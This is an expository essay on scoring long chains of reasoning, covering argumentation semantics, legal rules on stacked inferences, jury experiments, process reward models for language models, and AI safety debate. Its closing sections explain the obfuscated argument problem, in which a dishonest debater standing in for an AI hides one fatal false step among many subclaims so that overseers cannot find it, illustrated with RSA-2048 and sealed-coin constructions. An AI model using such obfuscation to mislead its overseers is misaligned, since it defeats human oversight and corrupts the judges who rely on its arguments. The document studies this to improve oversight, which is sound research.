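For two supporters, the DF-QuAD formula is A + B − AB, the rule in the expert-systems manual that Walton discussed for convergent reasons. One certain supporter brings the combined support to 1, and *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) points out that the other supporters then become irrelevant. That is reasonable for witnesses to a fire, since one completely reliable witness is enough. But if the contractor already had his permit, DF-QuAD would treat the school as certain to open on time, even if he had no steel.

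The same misreading keeps a refuted argument's score high. When the rival proves that the soil is contaminated, the soil condition drops to 0, but the other nine supporters keep the claim at 0.9999999995. In a debate, an opponent who found such a fatal flaw would change the score by less than one part in a billion.

The fault lies in the network. An ordinary network has only arrows from one argument to another, and each arrow stands for a separate reason, so there is no way to draw ten arrows that count only together.

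DF-QuAD can work reasonably well when the reasons really are separate. In Freedman and colleagues' system, a language model lists short arguments for and against a claim, a second model rates them, and DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength from an initial weight of 0.5. The system then labels the claim true, false or uncertain. On 750 test claims, the best version was right 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 63.5 percent for the language model answering directly and 65.9 percent after it was trained on correct labels. On a second set of 1,746 claims, the best direct method did slightly better, at 48.5 percent against 47.1. But these networks were only one level deep, and each argument was meant to bear on the claim by itself, so the results don't show how DF-QuAD would do with a decomposition.

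### Repairing the network

The simplest fix is to draw a single supporter, "all ten conditions hold", and give it the strength of the conjunction. If that strength is calculated as a product, the node gets 0.349 and raises the claim from 0.5 to 0.67. If it is calculated as a minimum, the node gets 0.9 and raises the claim to 0.95. To choose between them, the board has to make the same guess about dependence as before.

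This repair also gives the claim's initial weight, w, a clear meaning. If y is the probability that all the conditions hold, DF-QuAD gives the claim w + (1 − w)y, which equals y + w(1 − y). By the law of total probability, this is the probability of a conclusion that is certain when every step holds and has probability w when some step fails. If w is 0.3, the result is 0.54, as it was when the board gave the contractor a 30 percent chance of opening on time despite a failed condition. A routine weight of 0.5 therefore assumes that the school has an even chance of opening on time when a condition fails. With that weight, the score for forty conditions is 0.51, and adding more conditions cannot bring it below 0.5.

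The board can also fix this by entering its doubts as attackers, giving the claim a weight of 1 and each of the ten attackers a weight of 0.1. Their combined attack is 0.651, which leaves the claim at 0.349, equal to the product of the ten conditions' probabilities. This works because one certain attacker brings a DF-QuAD claim to 0, just as one failed condition defeats a conjunctive argument. This method assumes that the conditions are independent and that the school can't open on time if any of them fails. The same ten estimates give 0.349 or nearly 1, depending on whether someone entered "the steel will be late" as an attack or "the steel will be on time" as a support.

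For steps in sequence, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* describes networks in which each arrow has its own weight, which multiplies the strength passing along it. If the first step has a strength of 0.9, the nine arrows after it each have a weight of 0.9, and every later step has an initial weight of 0, DF-QuAD gives the last step a strength of 0.349. The zeros mean that no step can be true unless the one before it is, the same assumption that made the probability in Lewis's endless chain shrink to zero.

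### Longer derivations from the same assumptions

Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, build joint support and joint attack into their method. In assumption-based argumentation, a program applies rules to assumptions to derive conclusions, and an opponent attacks an assumption by deriving its opposite. In their example, a picnic is a bad idea if bad weather is forecast and no friends are around. Neither assumption attacks the picnic on its own, so the method combines their weights before applying a formula such as DF-QuAD. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.2, multiplying them gives an attack of 0.02 and leaves the picnic at 0.98, while taking the minimum gives an attack of 0.1 and leaves the picnic at 0.9.

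Rapberger and colleagues check four ways of combining the weights against a list of principles. One principle, which they compare to Occam's razor, is that adding an assumption must never make a set stronger. Another is that a set can't be stronger than its weakest member. The sum and the maximum violate these principles, and excluding them avoids DF-QuAD's error with the contractor's ten conditions. The product and the minimum satisfy every principle, as does the Łukasiewicz rule, which Rapberger and colleagues don't consider. The principles therefore prevent extra assumptions from strengthening an argument but don't settle whether extra assumptions should weaken it.

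Rapberger and colleagues give rules no strength of their own and score a derivation only by the assumptions at its base, so the same assumptions give the same score whether the derivation takes one inference or two hundred. This is right for a mathematical proof in which every inference is certain. But if each of two hundred inferences has an independent 0.99 chance of being sound, the chance that they all are is only 0.13. Rapberger and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding one assumption for each doubtful rule. In this example, multiplying the strengths of the added assumptions would give 0.13, while taking their minimum would give 0.99.

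### Probabilities for the inside of an argument

In 2013, Anthony Hunter proposed defining the strength of a logically valid argument as the probability that all its premises are true. In the contractor example, this strength is 0.349 if the conditions are independent. Prakken (2018), in *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure*, extends the idea to arguments whose inferences usually, but not always, hold. He defines strength as the probability that all the premises and all the conclusions along the way are true.

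A simpler measure is the probability of the final conclusion given the premises. Prakken rejects it because it ignores both doubt about the premises and the steps between them and the conclusion. He compares two arguments that start from the fact that Bart is Dutch and conclude that he is healthy. The intermediate step is that he likes cycling in one argument and swimming in the other. The simpler measure must score them equally because they share a first premise and a final conclusion, even if cycling and swimming affect health differently.

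Prakken's measure applies the chain rule to an argument, which can require probabilities that the arguer doesn't have. Someone who argues from smoke to fire may know how often smoke means fire, but not how often it does given everything else in the argument. Prakken therefore assumes that each conclusion depends only on the premises from which it directly follows, unless there is information to the contrary. The argument's strength is then the product of all its premise and rule strengths. If the contractor's final inference has a strength of 0.9, his whole argument has a strength of 0.31. If only one step is doubtful, the product equals the strength of the weakest link.

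Prakken's formal definition multiplies the strengths of an argument's parts, and the strengths of their parts in turn, so it can count a reused step more than once. Suppose the groundwork and the crane both depend on the same permit. Applied literally, the definition counts the permit twice, so the permit contributes a factor of 0.81 instead of the 0.9 it contributes under the chain rule. The board should multiply by the strength of each distinct step only once.

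Prakken's measure can make an argument weak even if nothing attacks it. For example, an unattacked argument with two rules at 0.7 gets 0.49. This violates two of the possible conditions on argument probabilities that Hunter and Matthias Thimm had listed, one requiring an unattacked argument to have a probability of at least 0.5 and a stricter one requiring 1. Prakken defends the result on the grounds that an argument can be very uncertain even when nobody can construct a counterargument, for instance because it chains several doubtful rules. He suggests that a person might accept only arguments stronger than 0.5, and adds that the conclusion may still be more probable than the argument is strong.

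He also warns against using these numbers to choose between conflicting arguments. If 90 percent of people in Denmark speak Danish but 75 percent of English-speaking academics there don't, the argument that someone speaks Danish because they live in Denmark has the higher number. But for one of those academics, the more specific figure is the better guide, as it was for the insurer of the reckless driver. The two arguments rely on incompatible assumptions about what else matters, so their strengths don't come from a single set of probabilities.

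In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij stays within ordinary probability theory and measures an argument's strength by the probability of its conclusions given its premises. He calls the premises and conclusions together the "case made" by the argument. For the contractor, the strength depends on what counts as a premise. If the ten conditions are the premises, the school is certain to open given them, so the strength is 1 however long the list is, although the case made has a probability of only 0.349. If the premises are instead the permits, soil reports and contracts in front of the board, the ten conditions become conclusions drawn from them. The strength is then 0.349, and each further conclusion lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

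Like Kyburg, Verheij accepts that people can't always combine two acceptable conclusions. He also shows that two inferences can be chained unless the first creates a situation that defeats the second. This guarantees only that the combined argument has a probability above zero, so the conclusion of a long chain can still be very improbable.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that multiplying probabilities was the wrong way to measure an argument's strength. *Argument Strength, the Toulmin Model, and Ampliative Probability* (Freeman, 2006) discusses an example in which a respected art historian declares several paintings to be genuine Vermeers. If each verdict has a 0.9 probability of being correct and the verdicts are independent, the probability that seven are all correct is 0.478. Cohen doubted that the expert's word becomes less credible because she has examined more paintings.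 He preferred to grade an inference by how many relevant tests the generalisation behind it has passed. For example, researchers might test whether bees return to a blue food source because of its colour by varying its shade, position and smell.

Cohen is right that the expert's seventh verdict is as credible as her first. But a museum that advertises seven genuine Vermeers needs all seven verdicts to be correct, and a grade for the quality of her research doesn't measure how likely that is.

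### The contractor's argument under each rule

The table gives the scores for ten conditions at 0.9, for forty at 0.9, and for ten after the rival has proved one false. Every score based on a product assumes independence. The DF-QuAD and quadratic energy rows use an initial weight of 0.5 unless the doubts appear as attackers.

| Rule | Ten conditions | Forty conditions | Ten, one proved false |
|---|---|---|---|
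| Accept if no step is refuted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weakest link or last link | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Product | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz (worst case) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product, plus a 30 percent chance of success if a condition fails | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| h-categoriser, one node at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| h-categoriser, doubts as attackers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| DF-QuAD, separate supporters | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
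| Quadratic energy, separate supporters | 0.994 | 0.9996 | 0.992 |
| DF-QuAD, joint supporter with minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| DF-QuAD, joint supporter with product | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| DF-QuAD, doubts as attackers | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Hunter and Prakken | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Verheij, conditions as premises | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Verheij, conditions as conclusions | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0 |

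(Weakest link and last link agree here because the ten conditions are the argument's only doubtful steps. Verheij's strength is undefined when the premises have a probability of 0.)

The three main DF-QuAD versions score the same claim from the same ten estimates, but their results differ because their networks are drawn differently. If the board lets the contractor draw the network, he can make a plan that will probably fail score as nearly certain to succeed by listing its ten conditions as separate reasons.

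## How courts, people and language models score long chains

Courts have to decide cases that rest on chains of inference, whether or not there is an agreed way to score them. For a long time, many common-law courts tried to keep the chains short by refusing to let a party build one inference on another. According to *Double Indemnity*, a set of problems in evidence law, Rhode Island's courts were among them but later relaxed the ban.

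### The rule against an inference upon an inference

Suppose the police find that someone has fired a murder suspect's gun. A jury might infer that the suspect fired it, and then infer that his bullet killed the victim. The rule forbids the second inference because it starts from something the jury has only inferred. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania gave the reason in 1860: "No conclusion is reliable drawn from premises which are uncertain."

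The gun example comes from John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence. He thought the rule was unworkable because trials, science and everyday life all depend on inferences from inferences, so a court that enforced it could hardly try a case. He thought the judges who announced the rule were ruling only on the particular evidence in front of them.

The rule also limits the number of inferences when it should limit their combined uncertainty. It would exclude two inferences at 0.99 each, which are both correct with a probability of at least 0.98, but admit a single inference at 0.6. And the count depends on how finely someone divides the reasoning, just as the contractor could list ten or forty conditions for the same plan.

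The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with both problems in *Cora Pub, Inc. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1980). A Miami restaurant burned down, and its insurer refused to pay because it suspected the company that ran the restaurant of arson. The company was losing money, and six of its checks had bounced that month. The manager, who was the last to leave, said he had set the burglar alarm, but he knew it was disconnected. The company's records vanished, supposedly in the fire, although a fireman testified that the fire never reached the office. An arson investigator thought someone had set the fire, because it spread fast and he could find no accidental cause.

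The company objected that the insurer was stacking inferences, because the jury would have to infer that the fire was arson and then that the company was behind it. The Fifth Circuit rejected the objection. It explained that the old rule against stacking inferences came from a sound worry, that doubt about one inference compounds doubt about the next, but that almost any accepted inference can be split into smaller ones. Judges in civil cases should therefore ask how well the evidence supports each inference, and remember that every earlier inference may weaken it. The court sent the arson question back for a jury to decide.

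The same court noted that judges in criminal cases still routinely say that guilt can't rest on an inference upon an inference. Ordinary multiplication would explain much of the difference from civil cases, without any special rule about chains. If jurors are 90 percent sure that the fire was arson, and 80 percent sure that, if it was, the company was behind it, the insurer's case has a probability of 0.72. That is enough in a civil trial, where the threshold is just above one half, but well short of the 0.9 or 0.95 that scholars often suggest for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

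Some courts applied a softer rule, requiring the earlier inference to be established as a fact or to be the most plausible one available. Tillers describes these courts in *My 1983 Comments on Circumstantial Evidence and "Inference-on-Inference"* (2010), which reprints notes he wrote while revising Wigmore's treatise. L. Jonathan Cohen argued for a stricter rule, that every inference except the last should be practically certain. Tillers answers that most legal authorities don't state any such requirement. Cohen's rule would guard against weak chains, but it would also reject some probable conclusions. Three independent inferences with a probability of 0.9 each would fail his test, although the probability that all three hold is 0.73.

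Australian judges use a better distinction, between links in a chain and strands in a cable. A link is a step in a conjunctive argument, while a strand is one of several convergent reasons. If an intermediate fact is essential to the prosecution's case, the judge may tell the jury that it must find that fact beyond reasonable doubt. This warning would be wrong if the fact were one of several that each support guilt. Even when the warning is right, it covers each link separately and doesn't specify how sure the jury must be that all the links hold.

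### When a small doubt does more damage than multiplying suggests

Edmund Morgan, another American evidence scholar, thought jurors should discount a chain by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Tillers objects that this can badly understate how much a small doubt early in the chain weakens the conclusion, citing David Schum's work on witnesses who report rare events.

Suppose one of the thousand men in a town is a burglar with an unusual tattoo, and one other man has the same tattoo. If the police know only that a particular man has the tattoo, the probability that he is the burglar is one half. But suppose they have only the word of a witness, who is correct for 99 percent of men with the tattoo and 99 percent of men without it. If the police asked her about every man in town, she would correctly report about two tattoos and wrongly report about ten more. So if she says a man has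 the tattoo, the probability that he is the burglar is only about one in twelve, or 0.08. A juror who multiplied 0.99 by 0.5 would instead get nearly 0.50.

The juror mistakenly used the witness's accuracy where the chain rule requires the probability that the man has the tattoo given her report. That probability is about 0.17, and half of it is about 0.08. A step can therefore seem far more certain than it is, even to someone who multiplies correctly.

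Tillers objects more broadly that evidence rarely comes in separate chains. Later evidence can change how a juror interprets earlier evidence, and the juror may revise an impression of the whole story several times. He therefore regards the chain as a rough aid to thought and recommends occasionally stepping back to look at the whole. This is good advice for finding dependence between steps, but a juror who follows it still has to decide how probable the whole story is.

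### Two elements proved to 0.6

A civil plaintiff usually has to prove several elements, for instance that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. She must show that each is more likely true than not. If two elements are independent and she proves each to a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true is only 0.36. It seems that she should win because she has proved every element, even though her claim as a whole is probably false. A third independent element at 0.6 would lower the probability of the whole claim to 0.216.

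The legal scholar Laurence Tribe described this difficulty in 1971, and Cohen made it famous in a 1977 book. Cohen concluded that ordinary probability doesn't apply to verdicts. He argued that it deals with how often repeated events occur, while a trial reconstructs a single past event. But a probability can also express a degree of belief about a single event, such as the school board member's confidence in one permit, so Cohen's argument is no reason for the court to ignore the 0.36.

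Charles Nesson of Harvard defended the verdict for the plaintiff. He argued that once jurors find an element probable, they should treat it as established and go on to the next. He added that this method selects the most probable story. If two elements have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both are true is 0.42, and each of the other three combinations is less likely.

Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, reply that the defendant doesn't have to pick one of those combinations. He wins if either element is false, and the three combinations in which that happens add up to 0.58. The method also doesn't always find the most probable story. If a plaintiff's two elements each have a probability of 0.6, her story has a probability of 0.36, but a defence that denies only the first element has a probability of 0.4.

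Clermont (2013), in *The Death of Paradox*, reaches the same conclusion as Nesson using fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, and scores a claim by its least certain element. In one of his examples, Tom is 60 percent likely to be the person responsible for an accident, and that person was 70 percent at fault. Clermont gives Tom's liability 60 percent. Schwartz and Sober point out that this treats 70 percent fault as full fault, rounding it up to 1. Multiplication would then also give 60 percent. The rounding can make sense for fault, which may well come in degrees, but not for a yes-or-no question like whether Tom was there.

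Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo propose that jurors compare the two sides' stories and choose the more plausible. A plaintiff whose story has a probability of 0.4 would then beat a defendant whose story has a probability of 0.2. This comparison leaves out the remaining 0.4, which covers every possibility neither side has described. Defendants often win without offering a story, by showing that nobody knows what caused the injury. If jurors may count the unstated possibilities for the defence, they are again asking whether the plaintiff's claim is more likely true than false. Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, repeat that comparing stories does not avoid the conjunction problem.

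Saul Levmore argues that a plaintiff has to persuade many jurors to agree on the same claims, and that this extra burden can make up for not multiplying the claims' probabilities. He is partly right, because agreement among people who judge independently is evidence in its own right. But jurors hear the same witnesses and then talk to each other, so twelve votes are much weaker evidence than twelve independent judgments.

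### Necessary, but not sufficient

Schwartz and Sober's own answer builds on Dale Nance's 1986 essay. The paradox arises only if a plaintiff who proves every element must win and a plaintiff whose whole claim is improbable must lose. Neither rule follows from probability theory. If proving every element is necessary but not sufficient for winning, the conflict disappears, and a plaintiff with two independent elements, each with probability 0.6, loses because the whole claim has a probability of only 0.36.

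The usual instruction to consider each element can be understood as an "entailment check". A claim can't be more probable than anything it entails, so if one element's probability is below one half, the whole claim's is too, and the jury can stop. Passing the check doesn't show that the claim is probable, because the least probable element sets only an upper limit on the claim's probability.

To find out what the law requires, Schwartz and Sober collected standard jury instructions from 47 states (counting the District of Columbia) and eight federal circuits. They found the conjunction problem in 11 of 47 sets of civil instructions and 15 of 45 criminal ones. In the District of Columbia, for example, a jury that finds each element of negligence more likely than not must find for the plaintiff. Most of the other instructions did not require a jury to accept a claim just because each element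 was proved, though some of these classifications depended on whether "every" means each element separately or all of them together. Special verdict forms, on which jurors answer a question about each element, can create the problem even where the instructions avoid it.

Many people feel that Nance's answer is too hard on plaintiffs. A plaintiff must prove four independent elements to an average probability of about 0.84, or ten to about 0.93. Schwartz and Sober call this intuition mistaken and say it exaggerates the problem, because the elements of a claim are usually related. Breach of a duty of care entails that there was a duty, so listing the duty as a separate element adds no doubt. If jurors are 95 percent sure that the defendant was careless given that he caused the injury, causation needs a probability of only about 0.53.

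How much this helps depends on how strongly the elements are related. If a plaintiff must prove two elements that each have a probability of 0.6, the probability of one given the other must be more than 0.83 for their joint probability to exceed 0.5. Schwartz and Sober argue, without measurements from real trials, that such conditional probabilities will often be high, since the law admits only relevant evidence and relevant facts are by definition dependent. But relevance requires only that one fact change the probability of another, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.65 would be enough.

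Clermont notes that in practice plaintiffs with more disputed elements tend to do worse, because a jury has more chances to find one of them unproved. A rule that accepts any chain whose steps all pass is therefore less lenient to long chains than it looks. If a plaintiff had an independent 80 percent chance of persuading the jury on each element, she would win on two elements 64 percent of the time and on ten only 11 percent. But once she has persuaded the jury on all ten, their number has no further effect under the rule.

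### How people combine steps

In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets on drawing coloured marbles. They could bet on drawing red once from an urn that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from an urn that was 90 percent red, replacing the marble after each draw. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the probability of winning was slightly lower, at 0.48 rather than 0.5. They seem to have been influenced by the 90 percent figure and to have adjusted too little for the repetition.

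Charles Gettys and his colleagues studied inferences in which each stage starts from the conclusion of the one before. They found that people often take the most likely answer at one stage and treat it as certain at the next. Suppose the steel for a building has a 0.7 probability of arriving on time, and the roofers have a 0.8 probability of starting on time if it does but only 0.1 if it doesn't. The overall probability that the roofers start on time is 0.59, but someone who assumes the steel will arrive on time would estimate 0.8. Over ten stages, each with probability 0.9, she would ignore the uncertainty from all the earlier stages and still finish at 0.9. Nesson wanted jurors to do something close to this deliberately.

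Later experiments tested the legal problem. Goldsmith (1978) asked Norwegian law students how likely it was that a lighter in a stolen car belonged to the defendant, how likely it was that he had left it there, and how likely it was that both were true. The students generally rated the combination as more likely than their separate answers implied. *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine, 2024) describes this study and reports four new ones with mock jurors.

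In Irvine's first experiment, 766 people read about a house buyer who sued the seller for describing bad plumbing as "excellent". Some judged two elements of fraud, such as whether the seller knew the statement was false, and others judged four. They gave the buyer's case an average probability of 82 percent when the evidence was strong and 53 percent when it was weak. But the average was 66 percent with two elements and 68 percent with four. Irvine calculated that multiplying the elements' probabilities would have lowered the average by at least about 4 points, and the data ruled out a drop that large.

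A second experiment, with 93 participants, varied the legal instructions. Some participants read that they had to find for the buyer if he proved all the elements, and others read an instruction that allowed them not to. Irvine found no difference in the verdicts, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

The third experiment shows what people do instead of multiplying. Irvine gave 251 people twelve versions of a case with two elements, told them the elements were independent, and gave them the probability of each. Their answers for the whole case could be compared with the predictions of several simple rules. The last column of the table below applies each rule to one of the twelve cases, in which the elements had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6.

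| Rule closest to a person's answers | People | Score for 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 139 | 0.70 |
| Product | 21 | 0.48 |
| Lower of the two | 20 | 0.60 |
| First element only | 16 | 0.80 |
| Higher of the two | 8 | 0.80 |
| Second element only | 2 | 0.60 |
| None of these | 45 | |

About one person in twelve multiplied the probabilities of the two elements. A short lesson on probability before the task helped a little, raising the number who did so from 5 of 121 people to 16 of 130. In four of the cases, each element's probability was above one half but the product of the two was below it, and 68 percent of participants found for the plaintiff in all four.

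Some participants may have understood the arithmetic. They were asked how probable it was that the plaintiff had "proven his overall case", which a person could take to mean proving each element. But that reading doesn't justify averaging the probabilities. If one element has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.4, the average is 0.65, and someone who relies on it will find for a plaintiff who has failed to prove one element. On average, participants' verdicts agreed with their own overall figures in 11.2 of the twelve cases, but with the requirement that both elements pass in only 9.1. Schwartz and Sober's entailment check would catch many of these mistakes.

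Averaging is also easy to exploit. A contractor with ten conditions, each with a probability of 0.9, could add thirty trivial ones at 0.99, such as the town still having a road. The average would rise from 0.90 to about 0.97, but the probability that every condition holds would fall from 0.35 to 0.26 if the conditions are independent.

These experiments seem to conflict with the multiple-stage fallacy, in which estimates come out too low. But a forecaster commits that fallacy by multiplying cautious numbers, whereas someone who judges the whole by feel tends to end up too high. A judge who wants to avoid both errors should multiply explicitly, using conditional probabilities, and check the result against a separate estimate of the whole. (Irvine's participants worked alone on short written cases, so a jury that argues about the evidence might do better or worse.)

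### Language models that grade each step

AI researchers have had to choose a scoring rule for picking the best of many solutions that a language model writes to a maths problem. A second model grades the solutions. If it grades every step, researchers call it a process reward model.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to grade each step of a solution, using about 800,000 steps that people had labelled. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each problem gave the right answer for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent using a model that graded only whole solutions and 69.6 percent choosing the most common answer. They also tried scoring each solution by the lowest probability among its steps. Multiplying the probabilities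 did slightly better, but they called the difference minor.

The product and the minimum often favour the same solution because a wrong solution often contains one step that looks clearly bad. Suppose one solution has twenty steps at 0.98, and another has nineteen at 0.98 and one at 0.2. The products are 0.67 and 0.14 and the minimums are 0.98 and 0.2, so the first solution scores higher under both rules. The rules can disagree when the solutions differ in length and no step stands out, as they did about the two contractors' plans. The product can then be lower for one solution merely because its reasoning is spelled out in smaller steps.

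Later work found that the best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. Human labelling is expensive, so researchers often have a language model finish a solution many times from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that when scoring models are trained on these rates, the last step's score picks correct solutions better than the product or the minimum of all the scores. When the models were trained on judgments of whether each step is correct, the product and the minimum did better than the last score.

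A score that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer already accounts for doubt about every step so far. If that chance is 0.9 after each of ten steps, the solution has a 0.9 chance of being right. Multiplying the ten scores gives 0.35, which is too low because it counts the same doubt ten times. Using the last score here differs from the last-link rule, which ignores doubts about earlier steps. Before multiplying a debater's numbers, a judge should therefore ask whether each one is the probability of a single step or of the whole argument up to that point.

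All these comparisons test whether a rule scores correct solutions above incorrect ones, not whether a solution that scores 0.8 is right 80 percent of the time. Squaring every score would turn 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.6 into 0.36, but the program would still pick the same solutions and get the same percentage right. A rule that is excellent for choosing among solutions may therefore be no help in deciding whether to trust the one it chose.

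*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that even leading process reward models can be poorly calibrated. Their scores tend to overstate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, especially when a weaker language model finishes it. Adjusting the scores to match observed success rates reduced the error.

Multiplying step scores over a long solution turns small errors of this kind into large ones, while taking the minimum score hides them. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions makes the problem worse, because a flawed solution gets a high score when the model misses its flaw. A judge faces the same problem when a debater searches for the most convincing argument.

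Anyone who wants to treat a solution's score as a probability has to check it separately. They could collect solutions that score about 0.8, have people check every step, and see whether about 80% contain no error. The check needs to include long solutions as well as short ones, since a model whose step scores are slightly too high can look well calibrated over five steps and be far off over a hundred. It also needs to distinguish error-free solutions from correct final answers, because a solution can contain a false step and still reach the right answer.

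## Debate arguments in which neither side can locate the flaw

A model that grades each step of an argument can miss a false one. Debate adds an opponent who wins by finding the false step, and in 2019 a team at OpenAI began testing with people whether an honest opponent could find it.

### Experts, lay judges and icebergs

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments. Two people who understood physics stood in for the AI systems and argued before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, confusing problems that need little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to choose the correct answer more than 90 percent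 of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not a slight one detectable only with statistics.

The first debates were free exchanges of text, and they didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. They also exploited vague words, such as using "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the trapped air in one place and only the ice in another.

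The team responded with stricter rules. Debaters had to narrow the dispute round by round to one small claim, as in the 2018 proposal, and the judge decided the debate on that claim. A debater could also cross-examine a copy of the opponent from an earlier round, who didn't know what had happened since. Because people can't be copied, one version of the rules instead used a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes invited people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters.

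The team counted an argument as correct if a debater couldn't show a flaw in it, and this rule caused a problem that the other rules couldn't fix. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

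In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and said they had no solution. Irving and others had already pointed out that perfect play in a debate may require more computation than the debaters can do. The new finding was that people could create such situations while debating ordinary physics in everyday language.

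The evidence for this is only suggestive. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had constructed and examined a number of these arguments and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them at will. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later wrote in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, which sounds firmer than Barnes's own account. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still calls the problem the primary way debate could fail to reach the answer that a full examination of the argument would give.

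### Two debates that look the same

Suppose Alice supports her answer with 1,024 subclaims and needs all of them. In one debate, her answer is right and every subclaim is true, but Bob dishonestly tells the judge that there is a mistake somewhere and that he can't say where. In another debate, Alice's answer is wrong because one subclaim is false. Bob is now honest and knows the answer is wrong, but he doesn't know which subclaim is false, so he tells the judge the same thing. In both debates, Alice replies that a flaw is too unlikely to worry about.

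Checking one subclaim hardly helps the judge. In the first debate, any subclaim she checks will be true, and in the second, a random one will be true 1,023 times out of 1,024. If she starts out undecided, finding one random subclaim true raises her confidence in Alice from 50 percent to 50.02 percent. After 512 such checks, it is 67 percent, and she needs 911 to reach 90 percent. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can make that many checks doesn't need a debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

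An honest Alice wants to convince the judge that Bob would have found any flaw that existed. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons she may be unable to: the claim may be false, she may not know whether it is true, or she may know it only from long experience that she can't turn into an argument.

### A number with a hidden factor

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. Quick tests such as Miller-Rabin can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. Both debaters can therefore know that RSA-2048 has factors, although neither can find one in any reasonable time.

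Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out factors up to that point. She divides this range into 1,024 intervals and, for each one, claims that it contains no prime factor. She sets the boundaries so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to be in any interval. RSA-2048 has only one prime factor below its square root, so exactly one of her 1,024 claims is false.

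With a small number such as 8,051, Bob could check for himself. Alice might divide the range from 2 to 89 into 2–23, 24–45, 46–67 and 68–89, and Bob could find the factor 83 in a few minutes with a calculator. With RSA-2048, he has to guess. He has a one in 1,024 chance of choosing the interval that contains the factor, and if he chooses any other, everything Alice says about it from then on can be true. If he could always tell which interval to attack, he could follow her divisions down to the factor and so factor the number. The security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that efficiently.

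Counting primes can create the same difficulty. In the 2018 example of a false count of the primes below a million, Bob won because he knew which half had the wrong count. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly over short intervals but must estimate over longer ones. Suppose both know the correct total for a range of 1,024 short intervals, and Alice overstates it by eight. She can spread the extra eight so that her count for each half is well within the error of Bob's estimate. If she adds one prime to her count for each of eight short intervals, Bob has a less than 1 percent chance of reaching one of them by choosing halves at random.

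### Four subclaims, one of them false

The formal-logic example doesn't depend on any special facts about numbers. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be a claim that both debaters know to be false, such as "the bridge can carry the train", and let A be a claim to which both give a probability of one half, such as "the coin in this sealed box landed heads". Alice argues for F with two subclaims:

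- (1) A.
- (2) If A, then F.

Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If the coin landed heads, (2) is false, and if it landed tails, (1) is false.

Alice can now support each subclaim in the same way, using two more sealed coins, B and C:

- (1.1) If B, then A.
- (1.2) If (1.1), then A.
- (2.1) If C, then (2).
- (2.2) If (2.1), then (2).

The first two imply (1), and the last two imply (2). Again exactly one is false, and the coins determine which:

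| Coins | False subclaim |
|---|---|
| A tails, B heads | (1.1) |
| A tails, B tails | (1.2) |
| A heads, C heads | (2.1) |
| A heads, C tails | (2.2) |

For example, if A and B both landed tails, (1.1) is true because its first part is false, but (1.2) is false because its first part is true and its second part is false. When A is tails, (2) is true, so (2.1) and (2.2) are also true.

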